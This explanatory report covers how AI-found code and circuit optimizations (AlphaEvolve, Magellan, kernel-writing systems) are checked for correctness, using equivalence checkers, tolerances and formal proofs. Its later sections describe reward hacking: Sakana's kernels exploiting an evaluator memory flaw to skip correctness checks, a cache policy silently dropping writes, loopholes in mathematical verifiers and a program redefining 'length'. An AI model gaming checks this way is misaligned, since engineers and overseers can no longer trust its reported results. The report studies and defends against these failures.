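Spanner, Google's distributed database, writes new data into sorted files and later merges them into larger ones, a process called compaction. A heuristic influences when and how this happens. Any sensible schedule preserves the data, but merging too often writes the same data to storage repeatedly. In Google DeepMind's 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's changes to this heuristic reduced write amplification, the ratio of data written to data the user asked to store, by 20%. If storing one gigabyte used to cause ten gigabytes of writing, it would now cause eight. Less merging can slow reading because the database may have to search more files, and the update gives no figure for reading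 speed.

A compiler can inline a function call, which means replacing it with a copy of the function's code. This removes the overhead of the call and often lets the compiler simplify the copied code, but many copies of a long function make the program larger. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) evolved the rule for choosing which calls to inline in LLVM, the compiler project that also accepted AlphaDev's sorting routines. LLVM checks whether inlining a call is legal before it applies the rule, so the rule can only select among legal changes.

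After a day and a half, the search had found a rule that made one of Google's search programs 5.23% smaller than LLVM's handwritten rule did. The new rule has 143 lines of code and the old one 2,115, though the old one also has to make programs fast. One of the main things the new rule does is inline functions that a program calls only once, because the compiler can then delete the original function as well as the call.

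Across more than ten other Google programs, the evolved rule reduced size by 8.79% on average. This is probably the source of the 2026 update's statement that AlphaEvolve helped make software nearly 9% smaller. Google already had a neural network for inlining decisions that reduced the size of the same programs by 8.52%, so the evolved rule is only slightly better on size. Its main advantage is that engineers can read and maintain it like any other compiler code.

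Speed was much harder to improve than size. A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro ended with a rule that made the test program, a compiler, 2.4% slower than LLVM's own rule did. A search from scratch with the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not beat LLVM's rule either. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the best rule from the first search, it found one that made the program 0.61% faster than LLVM's rule did.

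One of their experiments is closer to AI training. Before a large model can run on many TPUs, software has to decide how to split each operation among them. Each operation has a fixed list of valid ways to split it, and a good combination keeps communication low without exceeding the memory limit. Chen and colleagues evolved a heuristic for a public contest on this problem, using five examples for the search and 20 others for the final evaluation. Chen, Novikov and colleagues gave a 2025 talk, also called *Magellan*, in which they ranked their result at that point fourth among 20 teams. They had not yet tested the heuristic in Google's full compiler.

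That problem is also only partly correct by construction, because each choice is valid on its own but a combination can need more memory than the chips have. The evaluator or the surrounding code has to check the whole combination.

### When an option is not really valid

A correct-by-construction argument depends on the code around the rule, so a reviewer has to read that code too. For example, the first version of tiled multiplication in the JAX guide divides the matrix width by the tile width and rounds down to get the number of tiles. The guide states that this version assumes the tile width divides the matrix evenly. If a rule chose a width of 256 for a matrix 1,000 wide, the program would compute three tiles in each direction, covering 768 rows and columns, and leave zeros in the rest of the result.

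The program would also run faster because it skips part of the work, so a search that measured only time would favor such tile sizes. A kernel can prevent this by padding the matrix, handling the leftover edge separately, or rejecting tile sizes that do not fit. The number of possible tile sizes is small, so an engineer can also run each one on a few awkward matrix shapes and compare the results with those of an ordinary multiplication.

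Gupta and colleagues ran into this kind of problem with their cache policies. A policy in ChampSim can skip storing a block, which is called bypassing. The simulator does not support bypassing for writes to the last-level cache, and a check in its code is supposed to prevent it. But compilers remove such checks when they optimize for speed, and the team needed the optimized version because some simulations took more than 12 hours.

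One evolved policy, Policy12, bypassed writes anyway. In the simulator, the written data disappeared, so the processor never had to send it to main memory. The policy appeared to beat the best earlier one by 3% to 4%. On a real chip, a program would have lost its data. ChampSim replays a recording of a program's instructions without computing the program's results, so the lost data never produced a wrong answer that could have revealed the mistake.

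The fix is to put the validity check in code that always runs and have it reject any candidate that fails. Borg's feasibility check is stronger in this respect because it runs in production, before the rule is applied to any machine.

A valid choice in Borg can still disrupt other jobs. Borg counts a machine as feasible if the new job would fit after Borg stopped some lower-priority tasks, which then go back in the queue. When placing lower-priority jobs, Borg also calculates free capacity from the running tasks' likely usage, which can be less than they requested. If they use more than expected, the machine can run out of memory. A placement is valid if Borg's policies allow it, which is a weaker guarantee than a valid tile size gives.

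### When the workload changes

A rule's choices can get worse even when they are all still valid. Gupta and colleagues found an example in Mockingjay, a cache policy designed by people. It was the best earlier policy on SPEC 2006, where it was 7.0% faster than LRU, but it was 9.5% slower on the Google workloads. Those programs are much larger and switch between tasks more often, so the patterns Mockingjay relies on are less useful.

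Rules that a search has fitted to one workload face the same risk. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) used their own system, PolicySmith, to evolve eight cache rules, each on a recording from a single machine. Every rule matched or beat all 14 established policies on its own recording. Across all the recordings in the same collection, the rules beat all 14 policies on between 14% and 64% of recordings, depending on the rule.

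This test is demanding because a rule fails if even one of the 14 does better. One of the rules had the second-best average result on 105 recordings. Dwivedula and colleagues conclude that the rules did not overfit to a single recording. But the rules' results varied widely, and a team that deployed the weakest one on similar machines would often have done better with an existing rule.

Held-out data protect against this only if they differ from the search data as future data will. Google tested the scheduling rule on more recent workloads, which gives some evidence about change over time. The held-out tile shapes came from the same collection as the search shapes, so they test new shapes from current users but not the shapes of a future model. Chen and colleagues tested their inlining rule on four versions of the same program, taken a month apart, and its savings stayed between 5.75% and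 5.95%.

After deployment, an engineer can keep the old rule available and occasionally compare it with the new one. For tile sizes, this takes only a few timing runs whenever a new model introduces new shapes. Dwivedula and colleagues suggest starting a new search automatically when monitoring shows that performance has dropped, while the current rule stays in use. Each new rule would also be correct by construction, provided the surrounding code has not changed.

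### Fairness, and who can check the figures

An average gain in scheduling shows little about how the gain is distributed among the people who share the machines. Borg handles fairness mostly outside the scoring rule. Users need a quota to submit a job, and Borg takes jobs from the queue in order of priority, alternating between users at the same priority, so AlphaEvolve's rule can't move one user's job ahead of another's.

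The new rule can still affect how long some kinds of job wait. Among balanced machines, it prefers the emptiest, as worst fit does. Verma and colleagues found that worst fit made it harder to place jobs that need most of a machine, so the new rule could make large jobs wait longer even if it recovers 0.7% of capacity overall. Novikov and colleagues report only that overall capacity figure. An engineer could check for longer waits by comparing waiting times before and after the change, separately for large and small jobs and for each priority level.

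Only Google has measured the 0.7%, the 23% and the 20% reduction in Spanner's write amplification. Outsiders can check some of the rules themselves. Novikov and colleagues print the scheduling formula but not the tile-size rule. Anyone can try the formula on the month of Borg data from May 2011 that Google has made public. This would show whether it works beyond the workloads it was fitted to, but the jobs are too old to confirm or refute the 0.7%. Chen and colleagues print their inlining rule, so anyone who can build LLVM can measure how much smaller it makes their own programs.

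## Showing that rewritten code or circuitry computes the same thing

AlphaEvolve edited the calculation itself in the attention kernel and the TPU circuit, whereas a new scheduling rule or tile size leaves the calculation unchanged. Any edit to the calculation could have changed the answer, so someone has to show that the new version is functionally equivalent to the old one.

When a circuit works with whole numbers, software can often prove that a rewritten version gives exactly the same output. A kernel works with rounded numbers, so even a correct rewrite usually changes the last digits of the output.

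### The attention kernel

Attention lets a transformer combine information from different parts of a text. For each position, the model computes a score for every position it can draw on. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by dividing eˣ for each score x by the total of these exponentials over all the scores. The model then uses the weights to take a weighted average of the numbers stored at those positions.

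A simple program stores every score before applying softmax. A text with 10,000 positions can have 100 million scores, so the chip spends much of its time moving them in and out of main memory. FlashAttention, the usual way to compute attention, works through the scores in tiles and never stores the full table. It keeps a running sum, which it corrects whenever a larger score appears:

```
m = −∞,  d = 0
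for each score x:
    new_m = max(m, x)
    d     = d · e^(m − new_m) + e^(x − new_m)
    m     = new_m
weight for score x = e^(x − m) / d
```

For the scores 1, 3 and 2, d is 1, then 1.135, then 1.503, and the weights are 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. The simple formula gives the same weights. Subtracting the largest score also prevents overflow, since e⁸⁹ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

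AlphaEvolve directly edited the intermediate code that the XLA compiler produces for Google's FlashAttention kernel and for the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. Edits to this code can change how data moves through memory and when each operation runs. Novikov and colleagues report a 32% speedup for the kernel and 15% for the surrounding steps. They do not report a combined speedup or describe the edits.

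During the search, the evaluator ran each candidate and the unmodified code on the same random inputs and compared the results. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

Novikov and colleagues do not say how the experts did this. The experts may have read the code line by line, written a proof by hand or used a proof tool, and these methods are not equally reliable. It is also unclear who the experts were, whether they considered rounding, and whether "all possible inputs" covers other matrix shapes. AlphaEvolve tuned the code for one configuration, so the claim may cover only the values that configuration can receive.

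*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project's checks in more detail. The project sped up kernels that calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, making one central operation 2.5 times as fast. To check that operation, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the output and compared it with the expected answer. A programmer then reviewed the best program before adding it to the library. Gorantala and colleagues say an automatic equivalence check could reduce this reviewing, but they call building one "an unsolved research problem".

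The largest single saving shows why the reviewer has to look beyond the edited lines. AlphaEvolve removed a step that converted numbers to 8-bit integers, which cut the running time from 6.29 to 3.35 milliseconds. The numbers were already in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that holds every whole number up to 256 exactly, and earlier steps guarantee they lie between 0 and 255. If a later change let a number reach 257, bfloat16 would round it to 256 and the kernel could give a wrong answer.

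### What tests on random inputs miss

Comparing a new kernel with a trusted one on random inputs is standard practice well beyond Google. In *RACER*, Vu and Tan (2026) examined 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects and found 82 bugs, 76 of them new. Maintainers or other developers had confirmed 41 of the new bugs when the paper was written.

Vu and Tan sorted the bugs by why a test can miss them. They also judged how many of them the usual test would find if it could try every possible input with the settings that trigger each bug.

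| Why a test can miss the bug | Bugs | Found by trying every input |
|---|---|---|
| Only a rare input value triggers it | 7 | 7 |
| The result depends on leftover memory or on settings the test never varies | 11 | 0 |
| The kernel also writes outside its output | 6 | 0 |
| The error is smaller than the test allows | 6 | 0 |
| Other reasons, such as untested code or timing between threads | 52 | 40 |

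The hardshrink function, for example, should replace every number from −0.5 to 0.5, including both endpoints, with zero. One library's kernel left the endpoints unchanged. Random inputs almost never include exactly 0.5, so a test that uses them would probably miss the error.

Another kernel correctly computed an output of 64 numbers but wrote 4,096, so the other 4,032 overwrote memory beyond the output. The kernel would pass a test that checks only the 64 results.

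Better-designed tests could catch some of these bugs, but more random inputs would help little. An engineer can test the values at which a function's behavior changes, fill the output memory with junk before each run, and place known values just after the output to see whether the kernel overwrites them. Such tests matter more for AlphaEvolve than for a human programmer, because its search tries thousands of programs and keeps any fast one that passes. Some kernel benchmarks have accepted wrong programs in this way.

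The bugs in the fourth row are harder to catch. In one, a kernel calculated the variance of some data, a measure of how spread out the values are, from a stored number that included a small constant, ε. It should have subtracted ε but added it instead, so its answer was too large by 2ε. If ε is 0.00001 and the true variance is 1, the kernel returns 1.00002, which looks like a rounding error. If the true variance is 0.00001, the answer is three times too large, but a test that allows errors of up to 0.0001 still accepts it.

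### Why a correct kernel can give a different answer

Tests have to allow small errors because the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so near 100 million the available numbers are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100 million therefore changes nothing:

```
(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0
(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1     = 1
```

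The two lines are equal in ordinary algebra, and neither is a programming error. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) notes that optimized kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit, because most optimizations reorder the arithmetic to divide it among threads.

Changing a kernel's tile size can also change its result, because it changes the order of the additions. Suppose a kernel adds 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and 1, whose true sum is 2. Adding them one at a time in 32-bit arithmetic gives 1. If the kernel adds them in tiles of two and then combines the tiles, both 1s are lost to rounding and the result is 0. The difference is normally confined to the last digits, but it can be large relative to the result when large numbers cancel, as they do here.

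In practice, then, "equivalent" usually means "within a tolerance". A typical test accepts a result if

```
|new − reference| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |reference|
```

If the tolerance is too small, the test rejects correct kernels, and if the tolerance is too large, the test misses bugs like the one with ε. The reference kernel's output is also rounded, so it may be less accurate than the new kernel's. An engineer can avoid penalizing the more accurate kernel by running the calculation once in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring both kernels' errors against that result.

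### When small differences matter

Most rounding errors do little harm to training because some push a number up and others push it down, but errors that all push the same way can accumulate. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) studied a known failure of training with FlashAttention in bfloat16, in which the loss suddenly shoots up after a period of normal training. They traced it to rounding errors in the attention calculation that were biased in one direction. The model's internal representations had also become similar from step to step, so the errors kept pushing the parameters the same way. Removing the bias with a small change to the kernel made training stable.

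An engineer can check a kernel for bias by averaging its signed errors. The average should be close to zero if positive and negative errors are equally common, but a biased kernel has a clearly positive or negative average even if every error is within the tolerance. Vu and Tan warn that errors from the ε bug could also build up over millions of training steps, though they did not train a model to test this.

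Small differences also cause problems in reinforcement learning, which many developers use late in training a language model. One program, the inference engine, generates answers quickly. Another, the training engine, recalculates how likely the model was to produce each token (a word or part of a word) and uses the result to adjust the model's parameters. Both run the same model, but with different kernels, so they calculate slightly different probabilities.

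These differences multiply over a long answer. If one engine assigns every token a probability 0.1% higher, it assigns a 5,000-token answer a probability about 150 times as high. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, identify bfloat16's rounding as the main cause. Switching to FP16, another 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision, largely removed the mismatch and made training more stable.

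This makes the division between training and inference components less clear. A faster attention kernel for inference, such as AlphaEvolve's, would become part of training if a developer used it to generate answers for reinforcement learning. Novikov and colleagues do not report that Google has done so.

Compilers can also introduce errors. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes one case. Anthropic's software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable candidates for the next token. A fault in the XLA compiler for TPUs sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were on.

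An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler fault. Anthropic had added the workaround because some operations ran in 16-bit arithmetic and others in 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. The fault appeared when engineers fixed this problem and removed the workaround. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

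The fault affected answers to users, not training, but AlphaEvolve's attention kernel went through the GPU version of the same compiler. Later compiler stages still process the intermediate code after AlphaEvolve edits it, so a proof about that code would not cover the instructions the chip runs. To cover those, the engineer also has to test the compiled kernel at the batch sizes users will need.

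### Removing bits from a TPU circuit

Circuits that work with whole numbers avoid the problem of rounding. This invented example, in the hardware language Verilog, multiplies two 2-bit numbers:

```
input  [1:0] a, b;     // two bits each, so 0 to 3
output [4:0] p;        // five bits, so 0 to 31
assign p = a * b;
```

The largest possible product of two 2-bit inputs is 3 × 3 = 9, or 1001 in binary, which fits in four bits. The fifth output bit is always 0, so a designer can change `[4:0]` to `[3:0]` and remove a wire and any logic that handles it. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of inputs, and trying them all proves that the change is safe.

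Testing every input soon becomes impractical for wider numbers. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. Designers use formal equivalence checking instead. The tool feeds the same inputs to the old and new circuits and adds an output that is 1 when their results differ and 0 otherwise. A solver then looks for an input that makes this output 1. If it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent, and if it finds one, the designer has an example of the error.

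The solver saves time by ruling out many inputs at once. If a is 0, for example, the product is 0 whatever b is, so the solver can check those cases together. Wide multipliers are still difficult because a single output bit can depend on nearly every input bit. Designers often make the proof easier by matching smaller parts of the two circuits and proving those equivalent first.

Some bits are unnecessary only because of the surrounding circuit. If an earlier part of the chip never sends 3 as the value of a, the largest product is 2 × 3 = 6, and the designer can remove the fourth bit too. An equivalence checker will reject that change unless the designer adds the assumption that a is never 3. Someone then has to prove that the earlier circuit never sends 3, or the chip could multiply wrongly.

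AlphaEvolve had to reduce the area and power use of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit without changing the circuit's function. It started from Verilog that engineers had already optimized heavily and found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. Novikov and colleagues state that any final proposal had to pass robust verification and that TPU designers validated this one, but do not name the method. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the designers ran a formal equivalence check.

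Synthesis tools independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been just as small without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the area or power saved, and they present the benefit as finding the improvement earlier in the design process. The matching result is also some evidence that the change was correct, because designers rely on synthesis tools to simplify a circuit without changing what it computes.

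Google has not said whether the 2025 change is the "counterintuitive" circuit that Jeff Dean described in 2026. Both descriptions refer to a forthcoming TPU without identifying it, but the 2025 change was a simple rewrite that ordinary tools also found, which does not fit Dean's description well. In the 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues do not explain how the circuit Dean described was checked. A formal check matters most for a counterintuitive design, because designers are less able to judge it by reading the Verilog.

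### Proving that two kernels are equal

Driscoll and colleagues introduced the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels, Volta, in November 2025, six months after the AlphaEvolve paper. It runs a kernel on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula. If one kernel computes (x + y)² and another computes x² + 2xy + y², Volta subtracts one formula from the other, simplifies the difference to zero and reports that the kernels agree for every x and y.

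Volta proved that three versions of FlashAttention compute the same function as a simple attention program, taking under three minutes for each. The proofs cover one matrix size, with 16 positions attending to 512. Volta also proved that several kernels written by language models are correct. One of them, for an operation used in image processing, had gone through 13 rounds of optimization and ran about 80% faster than the standard PyTorch version.

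Symbols also help find data races, in which two threads use the same memory and the result depends on which reaches it first. A kernel with a race can pass a test many times and then fail. Volta found races in the last three of seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. Those three relied on threads staying in step automatically, which newer GPUs do not guarantee.

RACER, Vu and Tan's tool, extends this approach to larger and more varied kernels. One of its test cases is an old bug in vLLM, a popular inference engine, in which a kernel combined the wrong pairs of numbers. The correct output was c·x₀ − s·x₁, but the kernel computed c·x₀ − s·x₂. These differ by s·(x₁ − x₂), so RACER can give s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 as an input that produces different outputs.

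Many output cells follow the same formula with different inputs, so RACER can prove one case and reuse the proof. For one kernel with 4,096 output cells, it needed 16 proofs, and the time fell from 416 seconds to 34.

| Result for the 2,408 kernels | Share |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent in at least one configuration, with no sign of a bug | 70.5% |
| Possible bug, for a person to examine | 8.2% |
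| Ran out of time | 0.6% |
| RACER could not run the kernel | 20.7% |

Each proof covers one set of matrix shapes and launch settings. A kernel that passes at one size could still mishandle the last, partly filled tile at another, so an engineer should also check some sizes that do not divide evenly into tiles. RACER could not run some kernels, including those in which the data determine which memory addresses are used or which instructions are executed.

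Volta detected nine of the 82 bugs in Vu and Tan's study. The comparison favors RACER, because its developers used it to find these bugs. But the result also reflects limits in Volta, which does not support many of the instructions in these kernels and checks only one block of threads, assuming that the others behave the same way.

Both tools use exact arithmetic. This allowed RACER to find the ε bug, which a tolerance would hide, although Volta missed it. It also means that both tools ignore rounding. In exact arithmetic the simple softmax formula is equivalent to FlashAttention's, although a score of 100 would make the simple formula overflow in 32-bit arithmetic. Volta also treats a conversion between number formats as no change, so it would accept an edit that switched part of a calculation from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Such an edit can make training unstable, so an engineer needs a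 numerical test on realistic data as well as the proof.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) describes another tool, Dirigo, which compares GPU code directly with a reference written in PyTorch, the framework many researchers use, whereas Volta needs the reference to be written as GPU code. ProofWright and Kuiper use proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, but so far they have handled only kernels from the easiest level of a standard benchmark.

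RACER and Volta both read PTX, the instruction language for NVIDIA's GPUs. If AlphaEvolve's attention kernel ran on NVIDIA hardware, Google could in principle check it now with a similar tool. TPU kernels do not compile to PTX, which may be why Gorantala and colleagues, who worked on TPUs, still described automatic equivalence checking as unsolved in 2026.

### Writing the proof along with the program

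Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI went further in November 2026, with a system whose AI agents have to prove each program correct as they write it. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) used it to find quantum algorithms that need fewer resources. Testing these algorithms was usually impossible, because today's quantum computers are too small to run them and ordinary computers cannot simulate most of them.

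The researchers first write a specification in Lean, a proof assistant. The specification states what the program must do and how to measure the resources it uses, and leaves gaps for the program and the proofs. Agents based on Gemini 4 fill the gaps, and Lean checks each step of the reasoning. An agent could make its task easier by weakening the statement it has to prove, so a separate verifier confirms that the specification has not changed. People have to review only the specification, not the programs.

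For a simulation of nuclear fusion, the agents reduced the resources needed to about a twelfth of the earlier method's, measured as the number of quantum bits multiplied by the number of times the circuit uses one resource-intensive operation. The specification required correct results only for states that electrons can physically be in. Part of the agents' circuit uses this freedom by relying on the rule that no more than two electrons can occupy the same point. Like the missing bits in a multiplier, the shortcut is valid only for permitted inputs, but here the specification defines exactly which inputs those are.

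Some gains did not depend on proof. The agents reduced the resources needed to compute the arcsine function by a factor of more than 290, the largest improvement in the paper. They achieved a factor of about 260 using a restricted type of circuit that ordinary computers can test in seconds. With Lean, they could then use circuits that are hard to test, which reduced the remaining resources by another 11%.

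Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) notes that the figures come from Google and that its announcement mentions no independent evaluation. Google did publish the Lean library, the specifications and the verified solutions, so anyone can rerun the proofs. Outsiders can't check the attention kernel or the TPU circuit this way. Even with the proofs, they still have to judge whether each specification sets the right requirements and whether the earlier method is a fair comparison.

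The fusion specification also allows a small error, which would suit AI kernels. The proof shows that the program stays within that limit for every permitted state, while a test on random inputs shows this only for the inputs it tries. To get the same guarantee for an attention kernel, engineers would need a formal description of how the accelerator rounds numbers and a proof of how large the rounding errors can grow. RACER and Volta need neither because they use exact arithmetic.

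## Testing the evaluator itself

A search keeps whatever scores well, so a flaw in the evaluator can become a flaw in the winning program. If one candidate in a thousand gets a high score by exploiting such a flaw, a search that tries 5,000 candidates has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and will then use it as a parent for new candidates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the program gets no better at its task.

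| Flaw in the evaluator | How an engineer can notice it |
|---|---|
| Too few test inputs, or inputs that are too alike | The winner fails or slows down on new inputs |
| Tolerance too loose | A plainly wrong program, such as one that always returns zero, passes |
| Timing that leaves out part of the work | The measured time is shorter than the chip could physically manage |
| A score that stands for something else | The score rises, but the complete system does not improve |
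| Evaluation code that a candidate can interfere with | The score changes when the candidate runs in a separate process |

### Sakana AI's corrected speedups

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. Sakana claimed the kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. It also released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, which outsiders could examine.

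One Twitter user did so and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401*. In a number of cases, the flaw let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Its chief executive, David Ha, then put the likely gain at 10% to 100%, at most a doubling of speed, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarizes a Nikkei Asia report.

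That September, Sakana's researchers published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran a new version of their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the benchmark used for the original archive. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks they judged to be contaminated.

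Lange and colleagues left out 19 of the 100 simplest tasks and about 70 of the 100 at the next level. Their filter was inspired by the one in METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) but is much stricter. METR removed 43 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, according to Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model, classified the reference programs for most of the tasks Lange and colleagues removed as needlessly slow, so the 1.49 figure depends partly on those classifications.

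The new benchmark tests each kernel with several input shapes and starting values. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change each parameter. Lange and colleagues report speedups of up to 2.5 times for the forward pass and smaller ones for the backward pass, so testing only the forward pass would overstate how much such kernels help training. On input shapes that were not used in the search, the kernels for two simple operations lost performance, while a kernel for a more complex block kept its advantage.

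### Tasks with easy answers

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* explains that the benchmark checks a kernel by running it on random inputs and comparing its outputs with those of a PyTorch reference. This check works poorly when the task has an easy answer.

One task averages many numbers down to a single number, applies softmax to it, and finishes with a few simple steps. Softmax outputs add up to 1, so the softmax of a single number is always 1, and the task's final output is the same for every input. Sakana's system found a kernel that used the constant 1 and ran about 124 times as fast as the reference.

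This kernel's output is correct, so testing it on more random inputs would not expose it, and an equivalence checker would accept it. The task was meant to represent a realistic piece of a neural network, but it needs almost no calculation. An engineer can find such tasks before a search by changing the inputs and checking whether the reference's output changes.

Loose tolerances can also let a wrong program pass. Softmax over 10,000 numbers produces weights that average 0.0001. If the evaluator allows absolute errors of up to 0.01, a program that returns only zeros will usually pass. Lange and colleagues removed a plain softmax task partly because its outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01.

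*The FM Agent* (2025) describes a kernel-writing system whose developers tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001. A later system, *AutoKernel* (2026), still allows 0.01, though it also checks that repeated runs agree and that no output is infinite or NaN. Even with the smaller tolerance, a program that returns only zeros can pass, since softmax over a million numbers gives weights that average 0.000001. It is safer to set the tolerance as a fraction of the typical output, then confirm that a program returning zeros fails.

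### Timing and baselines

A CPU that starts a GPU kernel usually carries on without waiting for it to finish. If the evaluator stops its timer right after the launch, it measures only the launch time. The evaluator has to wait until the GPU has finished all the work that the candidate started before it stops the timer.

A chip's physical limits provide a check on measured times. Multiplying two 4,096-wide matrices on a TPU v5e takes at least 0.7 milliseconds at the chip's advertised speed. If a candidate is timed at 0.1 milliseconds, it must have skipped some of the work or done some of it outside the timed interval.

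Launching a kernel can also take up most of the measured time for a small task. If a task takes 0.013 milliseconds and launching accounts for 0.010 of that, a kernel that does its own work twice as fast reduces the total by only 12%. KernelBench's developers later enlarged the problems to make speed differences easier to measure, and the time for one simple task rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

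Random variation matters more in a search than in a single comparison because the search picks the best result. If 1,000 equally fast candidates have timings with a standard deviation of 5%, the luckiest will look about 16% faster than average, or about 3% faster if the standard deviation is 1%. *Kernel-Smith* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2026) kept variation within 1% by warming up the hardware, averaging repeated measurements, discarding outliers, and using an NVIDIA feature that makes launch times steadier.

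A speedup can be misleading even when the timing is accurate, if the baseline is slow. One KernelBench reference multiplies by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, as if it were a full matrix. Multiplying each row of the other matrix by one number gives the same result. Sakana's system found a kernel that does this and runs 51 times as fast as the reference. The kernel is correct, but a programmer could get most of the gain by rewriting the reference.

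Meta's KernelBench-Verified adds hidden inputs and uses a stronger baseline, in which PyTorch runs matrix multiplication in a faster, lower-precision mode. According to the AI company Turing, these changes reduced the best model's average speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than the baseline on average.

The evaluator must also confirm that the submitted kernel performs the computation itself. Du and colleagues found that models sometimes called PyTorch's own operation instead of writing a kernel, which passes the correctness test at about the original speed. They added an automatic check for this. Other kernels rewrote trivial steps, such as a simple addition, and passed every test without being useful. The researchers had to find these by hand.

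### Loopholes in mathematical verifiers

AlphaEvolve's users encountered the same problem in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the verifier, the part of the evaluator that checks whether a construction is valid. Some verifiers checked a condition that must hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, only at separate points. Others relied on small language models that gave unreliable answers.

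A verifier that checks a function only at separate points can miss violations between them. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every checked point, even though it falls to −1 halfway between them. A finer grid would catch this function, but a search could find another that dips below zero between the new points.

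A stricter verifier also limits the function's slope. If the slope never exceeds L in size and the points are h apart, every value of x is within h/2 of a checked point. The function can therefore fall by at most

```
L · h/2
```

below the nearest checked value. If it is at least this large at every checked point, it can't be negative anywhere. With a maximum slope of 10 and points 0.01 apart, the verifier would require at least 0.05.

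For one group of problems, the mathematicians used several checks in sequence. They wanted small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in grids whose coordinates are counted modulo a prime number p. To favor general constructions, they scored each program on many large primes. Google's Deep Think model then tried to derive a formula for the size of the sets, and they compared it with the actual sizes for several primes. One three-dimensional construction, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, has the formula

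```
p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8
```

For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the grid's 125 points, and a direct count also gives 53. Agreement for a few primes does not prove the formula, so in one case the mathematicians used another AI system, AlphaProof, to produce a proof that Lean could check. The four-dimensional case had no exact formula to compare with counts, and its proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so they checked that proof by hand.

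### How long it takes to state a problem correctly

The same paper reports that preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists inside Google DeepMind worked over many months to find formulations that led to valid solutions. That experience helps explain how preparing one problem could take only a few hours.

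Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues then studied 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe. Each had a 45-minute introduction and used AlphaEvolve for three months, with interviews after three to four weeks. They created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 210 each. One typical participant did a series of short runs with revised setups, followed by runs lasting several days.

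Many of the revisions dealt with reward hacking. In one case, a program redefined what "length" meant for a list. One participant said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". The software included an AI agent that checked each setup for known loopholes, and a quick test run that showed the scores and a picture of the result. These caught common mistakes, but Bäuerle and colleagues found that new hacks still often appeared during the searches.

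Making a score easier to improve can change what it measures. One participant wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. The number of planes rarely changed, so the search had little to guide it. Giving credit for cutting most of the edges would help guide it, but the participant warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a large penalty for each missed edge. Participants also separately tracked the best score among solutions with no violations, which shows whether a rising score reflects valid solutions.

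### Checks in working order

Before a search, an engineer can run the evaluator on programs whose results are already known. The original program should pass with a speedup of about 1. Programs that return zeros, do nothing or repeat their previous answer should fail. The engineer can then add these safeguards, roughly in order:

1. Write the reference independently of the code being evolved, and keep it and the expected answers where candidates can't read or change them. Compare speed with the best existing program, which may not be the reference.
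2. Generate new random inputs for each evaluation. Add extreme ones, such as zeros, very large numbers, repeated values and awkward shapes.
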